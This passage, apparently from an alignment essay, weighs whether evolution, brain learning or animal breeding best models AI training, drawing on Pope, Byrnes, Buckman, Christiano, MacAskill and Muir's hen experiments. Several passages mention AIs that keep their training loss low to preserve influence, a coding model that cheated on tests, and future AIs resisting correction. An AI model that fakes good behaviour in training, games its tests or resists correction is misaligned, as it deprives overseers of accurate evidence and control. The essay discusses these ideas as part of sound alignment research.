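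Kulveit replied that goal-seeking circuits evolved before brains did. Organisms without nerve cells find food and avoid danger. When brains appeared, the genome could tie their rewards to signals from inside the body, such as hunger, and the brain could learn which objects relieve them. Another commenter described proxy matching, in which a crude innate detector picks out the right concept early on, and that concept then replaces the detector. In imprinting, for example, a newly hatched gosling follows a large moving object and learns to recognize it. The object is nearly always its mother, but if it is a person, the gosling follows the person.

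These replies weaken the claim that the genome can't reach learned concepts, but each route relies on a cue that can mislead. The bottleneck therefore helps explain why human drives attach to sweetness and not to fitness. It is a weaker distinction between brains and networks, because a developer can't attach a reward directly to a network's concept of honesty either. That concept could form anywhere among the weights, so the developer rewards outputs that look honest. The developer still has an advantage, because gradient descent then changes the weights that produced those outputs, including any that hold the concept, while natural selection can't change what an individual brain has learned.

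### Engineers in the place of evolution

If gradient descent corresponds to the learning in a brain, ordinary human lives are better evidence about training than human evolution is. Pope notes that billions of people can be studied now, but human evolution happened only once. In 2022 he gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight in his expectations about how goals form, and evolution about 4 percent. In a later essay, he gave considerably more weight to current results in machine learning, and remarked in a footnote that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar.

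He doesn't claim that people want whatever their brains reward. Most people wouldn't press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible but killed a member of their family, so they are misaligned with their own reward. Their values are still fairly predictable from what they found rewarding earlier in life. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't use great power to rid the world of them. One reader objected that human values are whatever humans learn, so there is nothing to explain. The button example had already answered this, because it compares those values with the activity of the reward circuits, which can be measured.

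Byrnes makes nearly the same comparison. The genome corresponds to the code for training an AI, within-lifetime learning to the training run, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained agent. Engineers take the place of natural selection. He doubts that anyone will build human-level AI by searching blindly over learners, as evolution did, because each trial would take too long. If a learner needed months to build up common sense, its makers would inspect the result and fix the code rather than wait through millions of generations.

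But Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring. He imagines a designer called Ev who builds the first humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible rewards: pain for injuries, pleasure for sweet food, and curiosity to make them explore. She tests them on the savannah, makes some adjustments, and leaves. When she returns, they are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she designed. Although Ev chose every reward herself, she would have found it hard to foresee what people would care about.

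The story contains no natural selection, so the objection that evolution only shapes learners doesn't apply to it. The story's force comes from Ev's absence, which *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* interprets as slack, meaning room for a learner to develop in unexpected ways without close and continuous feedback. On this reading, Pope and Byrnes disagree mostly about how closely people will supervise future AIs, and the search space doesn't answer that question.

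Byrnes also doubts that today's language models closely resemble brains. In an early 2026 conversation with Liron, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he said that these models get most of their ability from imitating human text, whereas brains get theirs from reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and planning. He expects a later kind of AI to work more like a brain and to be more ruthless, and when pressed, he put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent. Although he rejects the comparison with evolution, he is more pessimistic than many people who rely on it.

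### Gradient descent in the place of evolution

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues for the opposite mapping. He matches gradient descent with evolution and human learning with in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from the text in its context while its weights stay fixed. The context includes the user's instructions and whatever the model has written so far.

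Buckman's case rests on how each process behaves. Training a network takes far more text than any person reads, and teaching it a new skill can suddenly ruin an old one. People learn from a few examples and forget gradually. A language model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context. Like training, evolution is slow and needs vast amounts of experience, and a lineage can lose abilities that its ancestors had. Buckman adds that evolution follows the gradient of fitness under certain assumptions, which makes gradient descent a more efficient version of evolution.

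He concedes that a genome and a model's weights differ in size. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes, over 200 times the size of the human genome. A model also starts each session knowing far more than a newborn. This concession matters for goals because Pope's argument relies on how little a genome can specify about an adult's knowledge and desires. Gradient descent can put detailed knowledge and preferences directly into the weights, without leaving them for the model to learn in context.

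In 2021, Byrnes had considered something like Buckman's arrangement as the case where the comparison with evolution would work best. He thought it an unlikely path to human-level AI for two reasons. The first was that training that rewards correct answers may produce knowledge instead of a learner, because a model that already knows what is in a biology textbook has less need to become good at learning from it. The second was that developers would have to solve the same hard problem twice, once in the training program and again inside the network. In the 2026 interview he admitted that language models' abilities would probably have surprised him, but he still thought they struggled in areas far from their training data.

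### Systems that reason at length and keep notes

Developers now train many models by setting them problems, letting them reason at length in text, and rewarding correct answers. During one attempt, a model may try an approach, find that it fails, and use the result to choose another. Gradient descent adjusts the weights only after the attempt ends, and the next attempt starts without the earlier context. This looks more like Pope's description of evolution than the training he had in mind in 2023 did, and one reader of his essay argued that very long chains of reasoning nearly meet his three conditions for a human-style jump.

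Some differences remain. A newborn brain has to relearn almost everything, but each new attempt by a model starts from weights that already contain a great deal, including much of what people have written about their values. Developers can score the model's reasoning as well as its answer, whereas natural selection has no access to an animal's thoughts. The inner process is also much shorter, since an attempt of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 12,000 times fewer steps than Pope's estimate for a human generation, counting each token as a step.

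The most important difference is whether individual discoveries survive. If a wolf discovers a better way to hunt, the discovery doesn't enter its genes, and selection can spread only a general tendency to make such discoveries. If a model produces a useful line of reasoning and gets the right answer, gradient descent makes the words of that reasoning more likely next time. Something the model worked out in context can therefore pass into the weights. In this respect, reinforcement learning is more like learning in a brain than like evolution, even though, like evolution, it has an inner and an outer level.

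Outside training, models retain much less of what they learn. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening another chat to see whether it remembers. It didn't, although a person would have. Byrnes made a similar point in January 2025 about publicly available models, which could build on their own conclusions only within a context or through further training. Many systems now save notes and read them back into the context in later sessions. An agent that works for days can summarize its progress and continue from the summary. The notes persist but the weights stay the same, so this resembles culture more than genes or memory in a brain.

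Each mapping fits only part of such a system. Pope's and Byrnes's comparison with learning in a brain fits the long initial training on text, which makes lasting changes directly to the network that acts. Buckman's mapping fits the agent at work, which adapts quickly while its weights stay fixed. The notes let one learner build on another's discoveries, which was decisive for humans in Pope's account.

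During a long task, an agent that misunderstands its instructions and records the misunderstanding in its notes may also act on the error for days before anyone checks, and no gradient step will correct it in the meantime. Users' experience so far is mixed evidence about agents' goals. Liron said coding agents had made him slightly less pessimistic because they did long tasks and then stopped and waited for instructions. Byrnes agreed that current models behave differently from the AIs he fears, but he expects those AIs to come from a different kind of training.

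Pope's case against a sudden jump assumed that AI development loses little of what its models learn. That is a fair description of what they learn in their weights, which companies keep. It is less clearly true of what they learn in context, since a model may work out something new in one session and have to work it out again in the next. Most sessions probably teach a model little of lasting value, and if its notes were full of errors, those errors would accumulate. But if agents become good at choosing what to keep, better memory could preserve a good deal of learning that is now lost.

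## The case that gradient descent is not selection, or is closer to breeding

Pope's objection concerned what each process adjusts, but other critics reject the comparison on simpler grounds. Some say that SGD isn't selection, because it trains a single network, with no rivals, reproduction or culling. Others point out that a trainer picks the data, tests the result and tries again, and conclude that training resembles animal breeding more than natural selection.

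### Criteria for selection

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. SGD has only one network at a time, so there is no variation between individuals. We could treat the network before each step as the parent of the network after it. Offspring then resemble their parents very closely, but every network has exactly one offspring, however well or badly it performs. SGD therefore meets only the inheritance condition.

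In 2001 David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn proposed a more general account of selection, meant to cover evolution, the immune system and learning by reward. They described selection as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with an environment, in which the interaction makes some things leave more copies than others. When a virus infects an animal, for example, the immune cells that bind to it best multiply fastest. A network in training interacts with an environment, the minibatch, but the interaction changes the network and doesn't affect how many copies it leaves.

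*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives the broadest criteria, which require neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly over time, some of its states last longer than others, and its present state lasts about as long as its recent ones did. The last condition lets changes build on one another.

One of Arthur's examples is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels that must spell a particular phrase. Someone spins the wheels at random once a second. If every wheel spins every time, reaching the phrase takes about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, it takes about a minute and a half, or about ten minutes if the letters must be found in order. The lock meets Arthur's conditions even though there is only one and it never reproduces, because the more letters it has right, the longer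 it stays as it is.

Arthur argues that SGD meets them too. Random minibatches make the weights vary. The loss is steep far from the optimum, so networks there change quickly. A small learning rate keeps each network similar to the one before it.

Arthur's argument about steep slopes is only roughly right, because a state can last without having a low loss. Suppose the loss is 50a² + 0.005b². At a = 0.1 and b = 0, the loss is 0.5 and the slope is 10. At a = 0 and b = 100, the loss is 50 and the slope is 1. The second state's loss is a hundred times higher, but SGD takes a step ten times shorter from it. The argument would also need changing for Adam, which trains many large networks. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so steep and gentle slopes produce steps of similar length.

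Arthur acknowledges a different problem, that the gradient biases the variation. Arthur compares this to selective breeding, suggests that including such cases does little harm, and says the neural network example is mostly meant to stimulate ideas. But the bias matters a great deal to how SGD works. The lock's wheels spin blindly and all the progress comes from keeping the letters that match, whereas in SGD the progress comes from the direction of the step. The randomness that qualifies SGD as cumulative selection isn't what makes it work. If an engineer computes the gradient on all the data at once, nothing random remains and the method no longer counts as cumulative selection, but it still lowers the loss.

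### Methods that do have variants

Evolution strategies come closer to selection, because they try many versions of a network. In a common form, trial i adds a random list εᵢ to the weights θ and receives a score Fᵢ. After n trials, the weights become

θ′ = θ + (α/(nσ²)) Σ (Fᵢ − F̄)εᵢ

where F̄ is the average score, σ² is the variance of the random changes, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a network has one weight, now at 0, and that trials at 0.1 and −0.1 score 3 and 1. With σ² = 0.01 and α = 0.005, the weight moves to 0.05, a value that neither trial had.

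In evolution strategies that blend their trials, the trials differ and the better ones have more influence on the result. But none of them has offspring of its own, because every trial in the next round starts from the same blend. Arthur describes a biological case with this structure, in which animals that carry more helpful microbes leave more offspring, but all the microbes go into a common pool from which the offspring draw at random. The offspring of a microbe-rich animal are therefore no richer in microbes than any others. The average still carries over from one generation to the next, so Arthur counts this as cumulative selection, though it fails Lewontin's inheritance condition. By the same reasoning, blending strategies are cumulative selection but fail that condition. Strategies that copy the best trial and discard the rest, like the search that Kucharavy and colleagues studied,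 meet all of Lewontin's conditions.

In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the variants are several attempts at a task by one network, which differ because the network picks its actions or words partly at random. Training then changes the weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 10 percent of its attempts and by method B in the rest, and that A earns a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2. These numbers match the shares and litter sizes of the wolves. If the model has one adjustable score for each method, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and has a learning rate η of 1, the average step raises A's share to 11.7 percent. Among the wolves, the share of long legs rose to about 14 percent.

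The difference is larger for rare variants. Selection multiplies the odds of long legs by 1.5 in every generation, however rare they are. The policy-gradient step multiplies the odds of method A by

e^(2ηp(1 − p)(r_A − r_B))

where p is the share of method A and the two r's are the rewards. If the model uses method A in 1 percent of its attempts, this factor is only 1.02. A method that a model seldom tries thus gains ground slowly even if it works well.

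In policy-gradient training, a network's attempts vary and have unequal success, but one attempt doesn't produce another. The network produces them all, and rewarding an attempt only makes similar ones more likely. The same is true when animals learn by reward. A rat that presses a lever for food doesn't copy the press but becomes more likely to press again. Hull, Langman and Glenn count this kind of learning as selection, and anyone who agrees has reason to count policy gradients too.

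| Criterion | SGD | Evolution strategies that blend trials | Policy-gradient reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could vary | Nothing, since there is one network | Trial networks | Attempts by one network |
| Lewontin: variants differ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lewontin: unequal success | No | Yes, through their weight in the blend | Yes, through reward |
| Lewontin: offspring resemble parents | Yes, from one step to the next | Only on average | Only in that similar attempts become more likely |
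| Hull, Langman and Glenn: unequal copying | No | Loosely | Yes, if learning by reward counts |
| Arthur: cumulative selection | Yes, with biased variation | Yes | Yes, with biased variation |

A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, applies the idea of selection to patterns of thought inside a network. Its principle is that we should expect an AI to have motivations that make it behave in ways that cause training to select those motivations. Some people predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, others that they will have a bundle of context-dependent habits, and others that they will have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research observes that all three predictions have the same justification, because an AI with any of these motivations could behave in ways that training favours.

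This use of the word requires only that a pattern grows stronger when the behaviour it causes is rewarded, so it doesn't need rival networks. But the principle alone is consistent with all three predictions, which is the same kind of tie between objectives as in Hubinger and colleagues' argument.

### Choosing a step and computing it

Defenders of the comparison reply that all the small steps SGD could take from its current position do compete, and that the step with the largest predicted fall in loss is selected.

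This is mathematically correct for steps of a given tiny length. But backpropagation doesn't try or score the other steps, and the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on how many there are. We can describe the output of any calculation as selected from alternatives, as when a calculator "selects" 4 from all the numbers after someone enters 2 + 2. Saying that gradient descent "chooses" a step in this sense only means that it computes one.

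Gradient descent also behaves differently from a process that compares candidates. Suppose the loss is x², the network is at x = 1, and the learning rate is 1.5. The slope is 2, so SGD moves to x = −2, and the loss rises from 1 to 4. A search that measured the loss at both points and kept the better one would have stayed at x = 1. Some versions of gradient descent try several step lengths and keep the best. These select the length of the step but still compute its direction.

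The word "selection" can also mislead by suggesting that training searches through all possible networks and keeps one with a low loss. A commenter on LessWrong objected to the claim that reinforcement learning must favour a model that deliberately pursues something close to reward. Such a model might score very well, but training may be unable to reach it if the models near it score badly.

Natural selection has the same limitation, which Arthur illustrates with a word game. Changing HEAD into TAIL takes four one-letter changes if any string is allowed. If every intermediate string must be a word, it can be done in five, through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, and some pairs of words may have no route between them. Neither process can reach a design merely because it would score well, so this limitation doesn't distinguish them.

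### Prediction and control

An essay published on LessWrong in 2026 distinguishes selective optimization, in which whatever works persists, from predictive optimization, in which the optimizer works out in advance what will succeed. Bacteria develop resistance to an antibiotic through selection, while a hacker breaks into a computer through prediction. The essay warns against treating selective optimization as predictive, because a selective process can produce something effective that nobody intended and that fails in unexpected ways when conditions change. It classes gradient descent on video games as selective and dog breeding as a mixture of the two.

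A commenter doubted that gradient descent belonged there, since it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. It also makes a small prediction, because it uses slopes to estimate how the loss will change. In the earlier toy network, the slopes predicted that the first step would lower the loss by 8.9, from 6.5 to −2.4. The loss fell to 0.65 instead, since an average of squared errors can't be negative. With a learning rate of 0.001, the predicted and actual falls would both have been about 0.089.

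The gradient predicts only how the loss on one minibatch will change if the weights move a very short distance. It doesn't predict how the network will behave after release, just as selection on wolves doesn't depend on next century's prey. If we classify optimizers by foresight, SGD belongs with natural selection, even though it doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, makes a different distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries an option, gets feedback on how good it was, and tries again, and only the final result matters. In a control process, every decision matters because there is only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can correct its course but can't go back and fly a different one.

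Demski puts SGD "solidly" on the side of selection, because engineers don't care how badly a network performs halfway through training, and trying one setting of the weights doesn't make another setting better or worse. SGD makes only small changes to its current network, but Demski sees this as a controller working inside a search, where each step has to be a good one because it uses computing time.

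By these standards, natural selection is harder to classify than gradient descent. When a type does better because it is rare, a variant's value depends on which others have already spread. Demski still regards natural selection as obviously a selection process, but he admits that it looks more like a process in which every outcome along the way counts, and that he has no precise definition. The same SGD equation would be closer to control if a company used it to update a network that was already serving customers, since each bad step would then do harm. The distinction between selection and control depends partly on what people use a process for, and it doesn't describe how the process finds its steps.

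Demski's reason for distinguishing selection from control bears on inner objectives. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally, which excludes plants, thermostats and perhaps guided missiles. Demski thinks a trained network could steer powerfully toward a bad outcome without searching through plans, as a plant grows toward light. It might then be severely misaligned without planning to deceive anyone.

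### The breeder's position

The objection that people direct training doesn't depend on how selection is defined. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training. He writes that the most important difference is that people can deliberately shape training, so animal breeding would be a better comparison.

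Christiano imagines breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. He thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. The breeders would improve along with the humans they breed, and he expects AI training to continue as systems gradually become more capable, rather than stop before a sudden jump.

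Under the four descriptions, breeding is an intermediate case. A breeder decides which animals reproduce, but mutation and recombination still produce the variants, and the genome still builds an animal that has to learn. Breeding therefore has the same law of change, update procedure and search space as natural selection, and differs only in the source of the score. If breeding gives better results than natural selection, the reason must be what people choose to score and what they do when they dislike the outcome, which none of the four descriptions covers.

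Dogs are the usual evidence that breeding does give better results. Over thousands of years, people turned wolves into animals that mostly live peacefully with them, and the breeds that attack people without provocation were often bred for aggression. A LessWrong essay favours the comparison but suggests that a superintelligent dog might replace its owners with better ones, who played with it more and loved it more deeply. The essay also argues that gradient descent instills values better than breeding does, because a breeder must wait for a useful variant to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight.

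The comparison with breeding is weakest for AIs that understand their own training. Christiano himself agrees with Yudkowsky that, beyond some level of capability, AIs with a wide range of motivations would keep their loss low to preserve their influence. A vicious dog doesn't pretend to be gentle so that breeders will choose it. Good behaviour in training would be much weaker evidence of good motives in an AI that could reason this way than it is in a dog.

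### MacAskill's list and the answers to it

In his criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, MacAskill argued that AI developers can do several things natural selection can't. They can observe an AI in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail, and use interpretability tools to see part of what happens inside it. They can shape an individual mind throughout training instead of picking among random genomes. They can also train against a desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection strongly rewarded. More fundamentally, he thought the analogy had limited value because natural selection had no goal of producing animals that would keep maximizing fitness in new environments, while developers will be trying to achieve the equivalent.

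Breeders have some of these advantages. They can test a dog with strangers and children, and refuse to breed from one that bites. But they can't adjust a puppy's brain directly, and most know nothing about its neurons. So MacAskill's case is stronger than the comparison with breeding, if the extra tools work.

Gillen defended the book by arguing that such tools belong to the whole process of development, while the analogy concerns a single training run. Other defenders accepted that the tools are relevant but doubted that they are good enough. One compared expanding an AI's options a little at a time to testing a rebellious general by giving him one battalion after another. His good conduct with a few battalions doesn't show what he will do once he has enough to seize power.

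A staff member at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute offered a different answer, based on the colour of tigers. A tiger looks bright orange to humans, but its prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for being hard to see didn't affect this difference. The staff member expects AI training to work the same way, changing the traits researchers measure and leaving others free to develop in directions nobody is checking. Dogs vary less dangerously, in this view, because every breed starts from the same well-understood animal. Even so, breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs and bulldogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

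A critic replied that the same flexibility is an advantage of training, because developers can specify billions of examples of the outputs they want, and nobody could breed a dog to speak English as language models do. The critic also objected to counting arguments because training favours simple solutions. The staff member accepted this but doubted the tendency was strong enough to remove the problem.

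The tiger example shows that a trait can escape selection, but not how often such a trait is harmful. It also depends on the prey never learning to see orange. A developer who discovers an unmeasured trait can start measuring it, as a breeder can. Another defender of the book doubted that this would be enough, because developers often suppress a fault without finding its cause, and the fault then reappears, for instance when a user switches to Portuguese.

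### Muir's hens

Poultry breeders produced a harmful trait in hens and then removed it. Breeders who want more eggs can select the hens that lay most. But when several hens share a cage, a hen may lay more partly by pecking the others and driving them away from food. Pecking can cause serious injuries, and many farms trim hens' beaks to limit the damage.

A simplified example shows how selecting the best layers can reduce the number of eggs. Suppose nine gentle hens share a cage and lay 250 eggs each in a year. An aggressive hen lays 10 more than she otherwise would, but her attacks make each of her eight cagemates lay 5 fewer. In any mixed cage, an aggressive hen lays 15 more eggs than a gentle one, since she gains 10 and doesn't lose 5 to her own attacks. A breeder who picks the best layers from each cage will therefore spread aggression. Once all nine hens are aggressive, each gains 10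 eggs and loses 40, so she lays only 220.

A breeder who compares whole cages gets the opposite result, because the gentle cage lays 2,250 eggs and the aggressive one 1,980. The comparison works best if relatives share a cage. Sisters tend to have similar temperaments, so some cages will be much gentler than others, whereas cages of randomly assigned hens would all be about equally mixed.

The geneticist William Muir reported such an experiment in 1996. He housed each family of hens together, without trimming their beaks, and kept or rejected the family as a group. Between the second and fourth generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 percent to 8.8 percent. Mortality was 9.1 percent among hens from an unselected line that lived alone, with no cagemates to peck them. Annual egg production for each hen placed in a shared cage rose from 91 to 237, largely because far more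 hens survived to lay. Commercial hens bred mainly for individual output died at much higher rates than Muir's in similar groups.

The breeders of the commercial hens wanted productive flocks but scored individual hens, and the hens did well on that score. Their violence therefore isn't a clear case of inner misalignment, because the fault lay in the score, as it may have with the coding model that cheated on tests. Muir corrected the fault by changing what he scored, without knowing which genes made hens aggressive or what went on in their brains. This supports Christiano's view that a breeder who keeps checking the results can remove a bad trait, even one that earlier selection had encouraged.

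Muir could make this correction because dead hens are easy to count and hens don't stop pecking to influence a breeder's decision. But he selected families that did well in crowded cages, so we can't infer from their low mortality there how they would treat unfamiliar hens in an open barn.

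## When a shared description supports a shared prediction

Inferences from evolution to trained networks face the same difficulty as inferences from Muir's cages to an open barn. A finding about one process gives us reason to expect the same of another only if it depends solely on features the two processes share. Otherwise, the finding may still hold for the second process, but we would have to study that process to find out.

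Pope and MacAskill list features that evolution and training don't share, and defenders of the comparison list features that the two do share. We can't conclude much from either list until we know which features produced the result in humans.

A shared equation lets us apply a finding about one system to another only when the equation covers that finding. A weight bouncing on a spring and the charge in a simple electrical circuit obey the same equation, with inductance in place of mass, resistance in place of friction, and the inverse of capacitance in place of stiffness. If a weight of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 4 takes about three seconds to go down and up again, a circuit with the corresponding values also takes about three seconds per cycle. But a spring snaps if pulled too far, and we can't infer anything about the circuit from that, because the equation doesn't cover snapping.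 Similarly, Frank's law covers the size and direction of a step but has no term for what an animal or a network wants.

A shared name is even weaker support for a shared prediction. Jade is the common name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A jeweller who had measured only jadeite would expect all jade to have a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, and would be wrong about nephrite, which is nearer 3.0. Natural selection and gradient descent could differ in a similar way even though both are called "optimizers".

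### How alike two mechanisms have to be

According to one popular account, a label supports predictions when the things it applies to share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. Wolves, for example, have similar teeth, coats and habits because they interbreed and share ancestors, so what we learn from some wolves usually applies to others. On this account, we should ask whether evolution and training are the same kind of mechanism.

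Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that we can't avoid relying partly on human convention when we decide whether two mechanisms are of the same type and where one mechanism ends and another begins. These decisions can matter in the study of memory. After surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes, he could no longer form conscious memories of new facts and events, but he could still learn new skills. A researcher who wants to predict which patients can learn to trace a drawing in a mirror needs to treat these as two kinds of memory, but one kind may be enough for a researcher who asks only whether experience changes later behaviour.

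Once someone has named a prediction, the facts determine whether two systems are alike in the ways that matter to it, so some groupings are better than others. The claim "evolution and training are the same mechanism" is therefore incomplete unless we specify what we want to predict.

Reiss (2017) counts a difference between two systems as important if it concerns a feature that makes the causal relation hold. For example, differences in digestion matter when we ask whether something that poisons rats will poison people, and differences in monetary arrangements matter when we ask whether printing money will raise prices. By this standard, the fact that genomes consist of DNA while computers store weights as numbers probably doesn't matter to a system's goals, but whether the system can represent the score before its drives have settled probably does.

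### Showing that details are irrelevant

Systems made of very different parts can behave in the same way. Water and oil consist of quite different molecules, yet the same equations describe how both flow, without any reference to molecules. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* describes a cruder case, a computer model in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. No real fluid is built like this, but the model's average flow through a pipe has the same parabolic shape as a real fluid's, fastest in the middle and slower toward the walls.

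*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) argues that a simplified model of a fluid explains how real fluids behave because physicists can show that the details it leaves out are irrelevant. Sharing some features with real fluids isn't enough. Physicists show this using renormalization, which repeatedly replaces small blocks of a system with their averages. This removes details, and systems that started out very different arrive at the same end point. Such systems are said to belong to one universality class. The features that matter for fluid flow are that particles affect only their neighbours, that collisions conserve quantities such as momentum, and that the system has enough symmetry. The shape of the molecules doesn't matter, but the shape of a model's grid can, because it affects the symmetry. An earlier model used a square grid, which has too little symmetry, and its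 simulated fluid didn't flow like a real one.

Batterman and Rice also discuss Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose that 20 males and 80 females produce 200 young. Each has a father and a mother, so the males average 10 offspring and the females 2.5. Parents who produce sons can then expect more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the numbers are equal. Anatomy doesn't matter to the argument, so it works for both birds and mammals, provided that sons and daughters take about the same resources to raise. But how males compete does matter, because the argument assumes that they compete for mates throughout the population. In some wasps, brothers compete mostly with each other to mate with their own sisters, so mothers do best by producing mainly daughters.

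Physicists can also be wrong about what is irrelevant. In a well-known model of a sandpile, falling grains set off avalanches whose sizes follow a power law, so small avalanches are common, large ones are rare, and no size is typical. According to *Universality* (2021), a team in Oslo found that real sand didn't behave this way but one type of uncooked rice did.

The philosopher Marc Lange objects that Batterman and Rice ask too much of an explanation. He argues that if a symmetry explains how a fluid flows, the explanation isn't incomplete merely because it leaves open other questions, such as why the symmetry exists. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of one. Lange may be right about a fluid we have already observed. But someone predicting how an unobserved system will behave is in a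 weaker position, because a detail they neglected could turn out to matter, as the square grid did.

The derivations by Sourbut and by Whitelam and colleagues, which relate natural selection to gradient descent, show that the exact survival rule doesn't affect the direction of the average step when mutations are small and symmetric. They don't show that the update procedure or the search space has no effect on which goals a system acquires.

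### The extrapolator's circle

Where nobody can prove that the details are irrelevant, researchers have to compare the two systems, and this can seem circular. For example, toxicologists test suspected poisons on rats because they can't ethically test them on people. To know that rats are a good guide, they seem to need to know how the poison works in people, and in that case they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

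Steel objects to assuming that rats and people are alike until we learn of a relevant difference, because extrapolation would then be easiest to justify when we knew the least. The same objection applies to people who treat evolution as a default guide to AI on the ground that nobody has proved the differences important.

Steel's solution is to compare only some stages of the process, especially late ones that any earlier difference would have to affect. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. People exposed to it get more liver cancer, but Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, notes that many of them also had hepatitis B, another major cause. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second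 phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans didn't. The remaining poison attached to DNA and caused a distinctive mutation, which researchers found both in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Without giving anyone the poison, they concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were.

Khosrowi points out that this works best when people have already been exposed and the question is whether the exposure caused their illness. It helps much less in predicting the effect of something nobody has tried, because the late stages haven't happened yet.

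Researchers can train small networks and see what goals they acquire, so they hardly need evolution as a guide to those networks. Evolution would be most useful for predicting what an AI will do once it is powerful enough to resist correction, since nobody can safely run that test. But no such AI exists to compare with humans, so researchers can only compare earlier stages in today's networks. They could check, for example, whether networks competently pursue a proxy before they pursue the score itself at all, as Hubinger and colleagues expected.

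### Transportability

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a mathematical treatment of which findings carry over from one population to another, which they call transportability. They start with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a mechanism produces each variable from the variables that point to it. They then mark every variable whose mechanism may differ between the studied population and the target population. Leaving a variable unmarked means claiming that its mechanism is the same in both.

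Khosrowi uses the example of class sizes. Suppose that a trial in one city puts children into small classes, and officials in another city want to know how many of their own children would pass an exam if they did the same. Let x stand for being in a small class, y for passing, and z for the quality of the teacher. If the cities may differ in how good their teachers are, but not in how class size and teaching affect exam results, only z gets a mark, and

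P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

P refers to the trial city and P\* to the target city, and do(x) means that someone puts the children into small classes, rather than observing which children are already in them. The formula takes the pass rate for each kind of teacher from the trial and weights it by how common that kind of teacher is in the target city. If 90 percent of children in small classes pass with a good teacher and 60 percent with a poor one, and 80 percent of the trial city's teachers are good, then 84 percent of its children pass. If only 30 percent of the target city's teachers are good, the formula predicts a pass rate of 69 percent.

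The formula fails if y is also marked. In another of Khosrowi's examples, extra lessons improve results in one place because children review what they missed, but worsen them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs help. Adjusting for how many children take extra lessons would then push the prediction in the wrong direction. Khosrowi distinguishes differences in how common a feature is, how strongly it acts, and whether a causal connection exists at all. Weighting corrects only for the first. The diagram doesn't remove the extrapolator's circle either, since someone still has to justify leaving y unmarked, but it shows which assumption needs evidence.

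Let x be "an outer optimizer selects on a score" and y be "the resulting system has an inner objective other than that score". Let z be the circumstances that affect y, such as how reliably a proxy accompanied the score and whether the system could represent the score early on. Evolution and training differ in z, which the formula could in principle correct for. But they also differ in their search spaces and in how they assign credit to a system's parts, and both differences plausibly affect how a score produces an objective. So we have to mark y, and we can't use the human case to calculate a probability for networks.

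Even without that mark, we would be short of data. The formula requires the frequency of wrong objectives under each set of circumstances, and we know of no case in evolution where a system could represent the score before its drives had settled, as a language model might. Officials would have the same problem if their trial came from a city with no good teachers. They couldn't tell from it how good teachers' pupils would do, however many good teachers their own city had.

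Part of the argument carries over from animals to networks. Whenever a process scores only behaviour, different objectives can earn the same score, so we should expect such ties in networks as well as in animals. Which of the tied objectives a network acquires depends on the marked mechanism, and we have to study networks to find out which one it is.

### Survival of the flattest

Flatness allows a more direct test because researchers can measure it in both evolution and gradient descent. A genome or a set of weights is in a flat region if small random changes have little effect on how well it does. Both biologists and machine-learning researchers have proposed that noise favours such regions.

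Suppose that type A makes 12 copies of itself a day and type B makes 8. Each copy has an average of U mutations. Every mutation kills type A, while half of type B's mutations are harmless and leave it as robust as before. If mutations occur independently, the number of surviving copies per day is

12e^(−U) for type A, and 8e^(−U/2) for type B

With U = 0.5, the faster type A leaves 7.3 surviving copies and the slower type B leaves 6.2, so A wins. With U = 2, A leaves 1.6 and B leaves 2.9, so B wins. The advantage switches at a U of about 0.8. Biologists call the slower type's win at high U "survival of the flattest".

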